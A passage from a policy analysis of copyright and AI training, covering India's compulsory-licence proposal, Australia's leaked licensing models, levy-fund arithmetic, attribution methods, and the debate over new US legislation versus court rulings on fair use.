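India considered a much more forceful answer. In December 2025 a committee set up by its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper proposing a mandatory licence for AI training. It works as follows:

1. A developer may train on any copyrighted work to which it has lawful access. The owner can't refuse.
2. The developer owes royalties once it commercialises the model, calculated as a share of revenue.
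3. A committee appointed by the government sets the rate, and either side can challenge it in court.
4. One non-profit body collects the money and passes it to organisations representing each kind of work, which pay the owners.

The committee rejected an opt-out because small creators may not know about it and can't check whether anyone obeys. It doubted voluntary licensing because of the cost of so many negotiations, which would weigh most on start-ups. Both points are sound, and the plan has real attractions for an illustrator. Nobody would have to find her, prove copying or sue. A new company would pay nothing before it had sales. (The requirement of lawful access also means that the licence would not excuse downloads from a pirate library.)

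Under a compulsory licence, an artist could not refuse to let developers train on her work. Even if she saw training as an invasion of privacy, she would just get a small cheque for it every year. The official rate could also be far below what News Corp or Universal can already get, since a developer with a legal right to the work has little reason to pay more than the statute requires.

Copyright owners and technology companies both objected, for different reasons. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, had dissented from the committee's plan and wanted an exception with an opt-out. In February 2026 it warned that legislation could displace commercial deals "that are quietly working". Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of copyright owners' groups from film, music, publishing and photography, quotes this warning with approval. It also says that the American government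 opposed the plan and that India has not gone ahead with it. The coalition campaigns against compulsory licences, so its account of why India stopped deserves some caution. Still, it is a bad sign for any licence when both the people who would pay and the people who would be paid oppose it.

### Australia's two models

Australian law has no general fair use defence, and companies have generally taken it to forbid unlicensed commercial training. The attorney-general, Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025 (*Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*). The government then consulted on three options, which *Copyright and AI* (Milicevic and Giles, 2025) describes as a statutory licence, a licence through collecting societies, and voluntary deals. The law firm Thomson Geer notes that the official paper recorded some apprehension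 among developers about the statutory licence.

By July 2026, AI companies were promoting a permit to train in Australia together with an "Australian Public Benefit Fund" for local creatives, according to *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (IMPF, 2026), a protest letter from independent music publishers and others. *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (AdNews, 2026) reported that Anthropic was said to be offering a pool of money in return for a simple system of overall deals. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared to reject such proposals that month, saying that artists must control the use, price and value of their work and that anything less was theft.

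Two months later Senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation document called "AI on Australian Terms". It contained two models, which Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes:

- **A threshold of deals.** Once a company has signed financial deals with enough rights companies, it may train on any unprotected Australian material.
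- **Extended collective licences.** A company signs with collecting societies and similar bodies, and the licence also covers people in the same industry who are not members.

Under both models, creators who want to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called this an exception "with an opt-out bolted on". That is a fair description of the first model but less fair to the second, which at least has a body that could pay everyone whose work it licensed.

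The threshold has another flaw, which the political debate mostly missed. If a company needs twenty deals, the twentieth owner can charge a high price because that deal gives the company the right to use everyone else's work, and the remaining owners can then no longer charge for theirs. Owners would therefore rush to sign early at low prices, and the record labels and newspapers that signed first would in effect be selling illustrators' drawings along with their own catalogues.

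Supporters can say that the present rule doesn't pay her either, since companies train in Virginia instead. The Australian government's stated aims included compensation, control and certainty. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia until the country dealt with the copyright barrier. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied that an investment conditional on a country rewriting its property law "is not investment". He said his organisation wanted properly licensed training in Australia: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

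That offer is more credible from Ormston than it would be from an illustrators' association, because APRA AMCOS already licenses most of the songs Australians hear.

More than 50 organisations wrote to Albanese on 19 October, in a letter published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' group. They argued that a safe harbour earned by paying into a fund or signing a set number of deals would take away owners' control, lower what they could charge, breach several treaties and leave Australia out of step with the United States. The last argument is weak because two federal judges in California have held that training on books can be fair use, for which a developer pays nothing. Even the threshold model could therefore bring owners more than those rulings did.

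The coalition makes a better argument in its letter of 2 November, which says that a fund reserved for Australians would breach the duty in Australia's trade agreement with the United States to treat foreign copyright owners no less favourably than its own. The Berne Convention contains the same principle. The government could try to avoid this duty by calling the fund a tax-funded arts grant unconnected to copyright, but that is harder to defend if paying into the fund is what makes training legal. If foreigners must share in the fund, far more people will have a claim on the same money.

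The coalition also predicts that models trained under the new rules could not be sold in Europe or the United States, but this is too confident. Under the Getty ruling, for example, a company could for now sell a model in Britain if it stores no copies. The EU's duty to respect opt-outs could be a bigger obstacle, since a company might have trained on works whose owners had objected in a form that Australia didn't recognise.

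Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, fears that the country will become a copyright "tax haven" for AI companies, as The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) reports. He wants companies to negotiate licences, or have a court step in, and warns of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). Such a challenge would naturally rest on the Australian constitution's requirement of "just terms" when Parliament acquires property.

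Sims helped design the 2021 code that pushed Google and Facebook into paying Australian news publishers. In 2024, Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would sign no new deals. In response, the government proposed a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers, according to briefing notes from the Department of Infrastructure. That design would be better for AI than the threshold, because signing deals would lower a company's bill without giving it a right to everybody else's work.

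The government had published no draft law when the coalition wrote, and the proposals were still under consideration in late November.

### Dividing 200 million dollars

If AI companies had $20 billion in yearly revenue, a one per cent levy on it would raise $200 million a year for any of these funds to pay out.

| Works sharing the fund | Payment per work each year |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | $400 |
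| 10 million | $20 |
| 2 billion | 10 cents |

The Anthropic settlement covered about half a million books and made a single payment of roughly $3,100 a work. A modest guess is that the owners of ten million books, songs and articles might claim from a fund. If the fund were $200 million a year, each work would earn $20, and raising that to $400 would take $4 billion, a fifth of the companies' revenue. A training set like Stable Diffusion's contains two billion pictures. If the same $200 million were divided among them, the illustrator's forty drawings would earn $4 a year, or $3.40 if administration took 15 per cent.

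The revenue base matters as much as the rate. If Australians accounted for two per cent of that $20 billion and the levy applied only to Australian sales, it would raise $4 million, or $8 per work for half a million works.

A fund can make large payments if few people claim. If ten million works are eligible and claims come in for only one in twenty, a $200 million fund pays $400 per claimed work, but much of that money would otherwise have gone to people who never heard of the fund. The music industry has had this problem for years. When a new American collective took over streaming royalties for songwriters in 2021, the streaming services gave it about $424 million that they had been unable to match to an owner.

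A levy is therefore a poor way to replace a lost livelihood. It may still be worth having as recognition, or if legislators spend the money on commissions and grants instead of dividing it. Two hundred million dollars would pay for 10,000 grants of $20,000. But a committee would choose the recipients, who might not be the artists whose work trained the models.

### Weighting the shares

Paying an equal share for each work would be easy to calculate but hard to defend, since a snapshot would earn as much as a novel. Paying by length would favour whoever writes most. Paying by sales or streams would send most of the money to best-selling authors such as Baldacci, who need it least, although their books may well have been more useful to developers.

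Existing collecting societies can often pay by use. Screenrights (2025) collects fees when Australian schools copy television programmes and distributes the fees to the owners of the programmes used. It made $43.5 million available to its members in 2024/25 under its statutory licences and other services. Training has no equivalent measure of use, because a developer copies the entire collection whether or not a particular item affects the model.

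Technical attribution is an attempt to measure how much each work contributed. The most principled version is the Shapley value, from game theory. To find one drawing's share, you would train a model on every combination of the other works, with and without the drawing, and average the difference. Forty works would require training over a trillion models. Nobody can do this for a real model, so researchers estimate the shares instead.

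One method, influence functions, estimates how much a given output would have changed if one training item had counted slightly more in training. The calculation requires the full training data and the model's parameters, so artists would have to trust the developer's result or pay an auditor. Researchers can test the estimates by retraining small models without the items in question, but the results often match the estimates only loosely. Running this test on a commercial model would cost too much.

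Even a perfect measurement would leave a choice between treating copies of a picture separately or as a group. If a thousand websites have reposted the fox drawing, removing any single copy changes nothing, so a method that removes one file at a time gives the most widely copied picture a share of zero. Grouping the copies first fixes that, provided the software recognises the cropped ones.

Other companies measure resemblance instead. Stim's licence requires AI music companies to use software that traces generated songs back to the music behind them, so that royalties can be paid. Resemblance takes less computation to measure than influence, but it doesn't prove influence. A new song may sound like one in the catalogue because both use the same four chords. Paying for resemblance would also reward style, which copyright leaves free for everyone. A legislature could do that, since a levy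 doesn't depend on infringement, but a human songwriter whose work resembles another's might reasonably ask why only AI companies have to pay.

Any formula also encourages cheating. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. A training fund that paid per work would tempt people to register millions of pictures, which they could make most cheaply with an image generator.

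## The case for and against a new statute

Compulsory licences, levies and a general duty to disclose training material all require legislation. People who agree that artists deserve payment still disagree about whether Congress or the courts should settle the question.

### Why judges may be the wrong people to decide

Lawsuits take years. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in May 2020 and won on appeal in September 2026, long after ROSS had gone out of business. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023 and *The New York Times* followed that December, but the parties did not ask for summary judgment until September 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). An appeal could easily take the case into 2028, and OpenAI has already replaced the models it was selling when the Authors Guild sued.

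Congress is not reliably faster than the courts. Officials began work in 1955 on what became the Copyright Act of 1976. Delay in the courts is a good argument for a statute only if lawmakers move as fast as they did on fake intimate images.

Judges also rule only on the parties and evidence before them. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued it offered little proof of market harm, so an illustrator can learn almost nothing from that ruling about a claim over drawings. A statute would apply the same rule to everyone at once.

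Courts are poorly placed to design a payment scheme, too. When Judge Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in 2011, he wrote that the treatment of books with no traceable owner was "more appropriately decided by Congress than through an agreement among private, self-interested parties". Judges do set some music fees, but only for the societies and customers covered by particular court orders. They have no power to create a fund for people who never sued. (Congress has still not passed a law on untraceable owners, so Chin's advice shows the weakness of this argument as well as its strength.)

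The best reason for a statute is that lawsuits leave out most artists. Illustrators who did not register in time can't claim statutory damages, and few can pay for a federal case without them. In 2020 Congress created a small-claims tribunal, the Copyright Claims Board, which can award up to $30,000 and modest statutory damages even for works registered late. But defendants can opt out, and an AI company has little reason not to. Dropping the registration requirement for claims about training would probably help more illustrators than a victory for the *Times*.

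### What the Supreme Court said about video recorders

Supporters of legislation can also cite the Supreme Court. In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984) the Court ruled for Sony, five to four. It held that recording a television programme at home to watch later was fair use, and that a manufacturer is not liable for selling a machine with substantial lawful uses.

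Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that policy and history support "deference to Congress when major technological innovations alter the market for copyrighted materials". Congress can hear from everyone with a stake in a new technology and work out a compromise, while a court has to decide between two parties.

But deferring to Congress also favored one side. Sony could keep selling video recorders, and the studios got nothing unless Congress acted. Congress considered a royalty on recorders and blank tapes but never passed one. An AI developer who quotes Stevens is asking for the same result, in which developers can keep training on artists' work and the artists get nothing unless Congress acts.

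Copyright owners can answer that Sony's customers did the copying, so the studios were asking the Court to extend liability to a manufacturer. AI developers copy the works themselves, and the Copyright Act already reserves copying to the owner. On this view, the developers need the new law, because they want an exception. Each side can therefore cite *Sony* to argue that the other should ask Congress for a new law. Which side is right depends on whether training is already fair use.

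If the courts rule for AI developers, Congress may respond as it did in two other disputes. In 1908 the Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of sheet music, because nobody could read it. A year later Congress gave composers a right over mechanical recordings of their songs, subject to a compulsory licence that still exists. In 1968 and 1974 the Court held that cable companies did not infringe copyright by relaying broadcasts, and in 1976 Congress made them pay through another compulsory licence. Both laws paid copyright owners but did not let them refuse the use, so artists who care most about consent might not welcome a similar law for AI training.

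### The case for leaving the Copyright Act alone

The main argument against a new statute is that fair use is flexible enough to have dealt with video recorders, image search and book scanning without an amendment. In *Zombie Copyright*, Lawrence Lessig (2026), a law professor and long-standing critic of broad copyright, objects that the 1976 Act now governs technology that no member of Congress imagined, and that no one accountable to voters has a clear way to ask whether its balance still makes sense. His complaint is mostly that copyright reaches too far, but an artist could make the same complaint about fair use.

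Detailed statutes also go out of date quickly. In 1909, when coin-operated music machines were a minor amusement, Congress exempted them from performance royalties. The exemption protected the jukebox industry for almost seventy years. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put a royalty on digital recorders, but in 1999 an appeals court held that it did not cover an early MP3 player, because the device copied songs from a computer's hard drive. Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026) reports that lawmakers and witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing repeatedly called for an update to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which predates generative AI.

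These laws aged badly because Congress tied them to particular machines or business practices. Congress also wrote the four fair use factors, and they have lasted for fifty years. A broadly worded statute on training could last too, but it would leave judges with much of the uncertainty that a statute is supposed to remove.

Opponents also expect that requiring licences would protect the richest developers from competition. In a 2025 essay, EFF pointed out that Westlaw had refused ROSS a licence before suing it, and that Getty introduced its own image generator shortly after asking a court to order the destruction of Stable Diffusion. In Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible*, EFF makes a similar complaint about the bill, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used.

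Licensing costs could favour rich companies. If ten publishers each charged what Amazon reportedly pays the *Times*, a developer would owe $200 million to $250 million a year before licensing any songs or pictures. Most start-ups could not pay that, though Google could. But legal uncertainty also favours rich companies. Anthropic could survive a $1.5 billion settlement that would have put almost any smaller firm out of business. A statute could also set fees as a share of revenue, as India's committee proposed, so that a company with no sales would pay nothing.

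A statute can address the risk to research more easily than a court ruling can. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, argues that a ruling against training would weaken the legal protection for search engines, book scanning and text mining by researchers. A judge who narrowed fair use in the OpenAI case might well affect all three. Congress could pass a rule for commercial training and explicitly exempt researchers, as the EU did in 2019.

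Developers might also move their training abroad. That threat matters less in the United States than in Britain, because the United States already has much of the industry's staff, computing power and revenue. Congress could follow the EU and apply its own rule to any model sold to Americans.

### Two sides that both claim the existing law

EFF brought several of these arguments together in late October 2026, when it filed a brief in the OpenAI litigation. McSherry and Noble (2026) argue in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* that the case affects billions of people whom neither side represents, including researchers, journalists, people with disabilities and anyone who shares material online. They use "rewriting" to mean a court ruling that narrows fair use.

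In August, EFF had compared warnings about AI to earlier fears about new technology. Hollywood's chief lobbyist told Congress in the 1980s that the video recorder was like the Boston strangler, and the composer John Philip Sousa warned in 1906 that machines would destroy music. Neither prediction came true, and EFF thinks judges should be sceptical of similar warnings about AI, because copyright "punishes infringement, not competition".

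Sousa is a poor example for EFF's purpose, because composers did not simply adapt to the player piano. Congress made the piano-roll companies pay them. This shows that a frightened profession can get a reasonable law, though it doesn't prove that Sousa's prediction would otherwise have come true.

The Copyright Alliance reads current law the opposite way. It argues in its brief that training serves no transformative purpose, that such a purpose would not decide the case anyway, and that the Warhol ruling undermines the earlier decisions developers rely on. If that is right, a court would have to change the law to rule for developers.

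EFF's point about unrepresented people is a good one, but it also supports legislation, because a legislature can hear from people who are not parties to a lawsuit. Courts do receive outside briefs, but Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, reports that most of the 52 filed in the last week of October supported the copyright owners. That is better evidence of how well the owners are organised than of what the public wants.

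Some copyright owners don't want a statute either. In 2023 the Motion Picture Association told the Copyright Office that there was no reason to conclude that existing copyright doctrines would be inadequate for AI. Film studios own valuable registered works and can afford to sue, so current law suits them much better than it suits illustrators. A new bill could also leave them worse off. Britain's plan to change its law began as an exception for developers, and a bill that starts as a ban could end as a compulsory licence. A developer that expects to win on fair use has similar reasons to avoid a statute, so the two best-funded sides may both prefer to wait.

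### Statutes that permit training

Artists who call for legislation usually mean a law that restricts training, but two of the clearest statutes on the subject allow it.

Japan's parliament added Article 30-4 to its Copyright Act in 2018, effective January 2019. It lets anyone use a work without permission, to the extent necessary, when the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Reading a comic counts as enjoyment, but running a million comics through a program to extract statistical patterns generally does not, so a company may do it, even for profit. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

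Much depends on how Japanese courts interpret those words. In 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said that training partly intended to reproduce the expression of the training works has a purpose of enjoyment, so the exception doesn't cover it. The exception would probably cover a company that trained a general image model partly on the fox drawings, but it would not cover one that trained a model on the forty drawings in order to produce close copies of them.

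Japanese legislators passed the exception before image generators were in wide use, so the artists who would object most had little reason to notice. When the agency consulted on its guidance in early 2024, it received about 25,000 comments. The government clarified the exception but did not amend the article. Artists who become angry after a law has passed have to persuade a government to reopen it, which is usually harder than stopping a bill.

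Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 is more precise. It permits copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. The developer must have lawful access to the work, which rules out getting around a paywall. The developer may not use the copies for anything else, or share them except to check results or collaborate on research. Contract terms that exclude the exception are void, so an illustrator could not prevent training by forbidding it in a website's terms of use.

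The Singaporean statute illustrates the idea with a program that learns to recognise images. A program that recognises a fox doesn't compete with the person who drew it, but a program that draws foxes might. The wording seems broad enough to cover both, although the example suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of image recognition. This repeats the problem with jukeboxes, except that this time the dated example favours developers.

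### The American bills and the White House request

Giella reports that members of Congress have proposed three measures that would make companies liable for some or all unlicensed training. A separate bill, the TRAIN Act, would help copyright owners find out whether a company used their work.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act in July 2025, days after Baldacci testified at a hearing that Hawley chaired. The bill would let individuals sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work without express prior consent, whether or not they had registered the copyright. They could recover their actual loss, three times the company's profit from the use, or $1,000, whichever was largest, plus punitive damages.

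This proposal comes closer to what artists ask for than anything in current copyright law, because it makes liability depend on consent and protects illustrators who never registered their work. If the $1,000 minimum applies per person and a million creators claimed it from one developer, the total would be $1 billion, less than Anthropic paid for half a million books. Because the claim would be separate from copyright infringement, a company might not be able to plead fair use. That appeals to artists but creates a risk for everyone else, since courts would have to work out how the new claim applies to quotation, search and other uses that fair use now protects.

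Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a discussion draft of more than 280 pages that covers copyright, child safety and other subjects. It would declare that unlicensed copying for AI training is not fair use. That rule alone would remove the developers' main defence and leave the rest of copyright law as it is. Companies would face far larger claims from labels and publishers, but illustrators with unregistered drawings would still have to prove a loss.

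The COPIED Act would restrict training on works that carry provenance information, a digital record of where a file came from. Artists could attach this record to a picture, and unlike a robots.txt instruction, it would in principle stay with the file when a fan reposted it. Public Knowledge called the original 2024 version "an end run around copyright law" because it would restrict how everyone, not just large AI developers, could build on existing work. The objection is reasonable if the restriction has no equivalent of fair use.

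In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House said it believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but it acknowledged arguments to the contrary and supported letting the courts decide. It asked Congress not to do anything that would affect their decision. It was more open to legislation on fake voices and likenesses.

In September the Justice Department told the New York court that training is fair use. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Department also argued that judges should not turn an unresolved policy question into a general duty to license, though it did not rule out future legislation. The administration has therefore asked Congress to leave fair use to the courts and a court to leave licensing to Congress or private deals. Each request makes sense alone, because judges decide fair use and legislators create licensing schemes. Together,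 they would let developers keep training without paying until Congress or the courts acted.

Congress could address generative AI without using copyright law. *ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that copyright may be the wrong tool for the technology's effects, which also involve data protection, consumer protection and antitrust. The argument is most convincing for lost commissions, because support for people who lose work would help in cases where a copyright rule would not.

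### Who writes copyright acts

Congress has often asked the affected industries to write copyright law for it. In *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History* (1987), the law professor Jessica Litman examined the record of the 1976 Act and found that much of the Act consisted of bargains among industry representatives, which Congress then enacted. She traced the practice back to 1905, when the Librarian of Congress began inviting interested groups to conferences on a new law. The piano-roll makers were not invited, and their fight against the resulting bill in Congress led to the compulsory licence.

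In Litman's account, the groups that negotiate a copyright law usually accept broad rights for owners and obtain narrow exemptions for themselves. Anyone absent from the negotiations, including industries that don't exist yet, is bound by those rights without an exemption. Ordinary people are nearly always absent. Lessig makes a similar point about the early internet, when record labels and Hollywood had effective lobbyists and the public had few defenders in Washington.

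A bargain over AI would probably include the record labels, film studios, news publishers and largest developers. Small developers, researchers and freelance illustrators would have much less influence. The result would likely resemble Australia's proposed threshold, under which a company that signed enough deals could train on everyone else's work. That would give the large copyright owners money and the large developers legal certainty.

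A new right might not help artists if publishers can make them sign it away. EFF cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who compares giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, because publishers will take the extra rights as bullies take the money. A right to payment that creators cannot sign away would answer much of this objection, but publishers would also help negotiate the bill and might resist that provision.

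Artists have sometimes won anyway. The 1976 Act lets authors cancel many transfers of copyright after 35 years. *Commemorating 50 Years of the Copyright Act, part 2* (2026), a set of conference notes, reports that the law professor Paul Goldstein described the Act's protections for authors as an important shift in the philosophy of American copyright. In 1999 Congress passed an amendment the record industry wanted, which could have stopped recording artists from canceling their transfers. Musicians protested, and Congress repealed it within a year. In 2008 illustrators and photographers campaigned against a bill that would have limited damages for using works whose owners could not be found. The bill passed the Senate but not the House.

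The two later victories, like the defeat of the British plan, came from opposing something specific. To pass a law on training, artists would have to agree on a text, and some would oppose any restriction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Generative AI and Copyright*, an open letter whose signatories include creators already using AI, objects to "onerous new copyright restrictions."

The dispute now extends to the official advice Congress receives. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would make the head of the Copyright Office a presidential appointee, Joe Mullin of EFF reported for Techdirt. EFF has often disagreed with the office, but Mullin opposes the change because it would make the office more political. Perlmutter, whom the administration tried to dismiss in 2025, remains head of the office while a lawsuit over the dismissal continues. If presidents can choose the office's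 head, its later studies may be more likely to agree with them.

### Prospects for 2027

Democrats will control both chambers when the next Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The plans lawmakers described to Reuters after the election covered electricity costs, independent testing of AI systems and liability for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). They did not include copyright, but the Hawley bill and the TRAIN Act have sponsors from both parties and could return quickly.

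Trump could veto a bill that restricted training, and he has dismissed the idea of paying for every work. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The law on intimate fakes passed with far more votes than that, but it threatened no major industry. Lawmakers could instead attach a copyright rule to a spending bill that the president needs to sign. That works best for short, uncontroversial provisions, such as an exemption letting freelancers bargain together. The White House has suggested that Congress consider such an exemption.

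Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative, doubts that Congress will regulate the AI industry at all. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* quotes a post in which he wrote that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and that Congress will not "bite the hand that feeds it". This is too simple for copyright, since film studios and record labels also employ lobbyists and have won many copyright fights. Their money makes a bargain among large companies more likely than a bill written for illustrators.

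A court ruling could change the odds of a new statute more than the election has. If Judge Stein finds that training was fair use, publishers and labels that now prefer the existing law will have a reason to ask Congress for a new one, but a president who agrees with the ruling can veto the bill. If the judge rules for the copyright owners, OpenAI will ask for a statute, and it would have the president's support.
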